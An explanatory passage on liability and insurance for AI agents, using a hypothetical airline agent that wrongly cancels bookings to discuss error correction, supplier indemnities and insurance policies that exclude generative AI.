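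Correcting errors quickly reduces the loss. If the airline notices the cancellations within an hour and restores 40 of the bookings before those passengers buy new tickets, it owes C$6,000 instead of C$30,000. To do this, it needs an alarm for unusual patterns, an employee who can switch the agent off and a way to reverse the agent's actions. Customers also need a person they can reach, because they will often notice the error first.

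*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* explains that suppliers resist open-ended liability because they cannot predict how each customer will use the AI agent. A sensible compromise would make the supplier pay when its software breaks a limit that the airline had set correctly, and the airline pay when it set no limit. Before the launch, the airline should check that the indemnity in its supplier contract covers its own losses as well as other people's claims, and that the supplier can afford to honour it.

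Insurance for AI agents may be hard to find on good terms. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the actuary James Li identifies two problems in pricing the risk: "The audit trail is thin, and the behavior is nondeterministic." An insurer cannot easily estimate how often an agent will make mistakes if the same request can lead to different actions, or settle a claim if nobody can reconstruct what happened.

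Older insurance policies often do not mention AI, so insurers and policyholders can dispute whether they cover it. Some newer policies exclude it. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. An exclusion may apply to every claim "arising out of" generative AI, so the insurer could refuse to pay for a cancelled booking even if an employee's carelessness contributed to it. An airline that buys separate cover for its AI agent should ask whether the policy applies to acts as well as false statements, and whether it pays for fees the agent wrongly waived.
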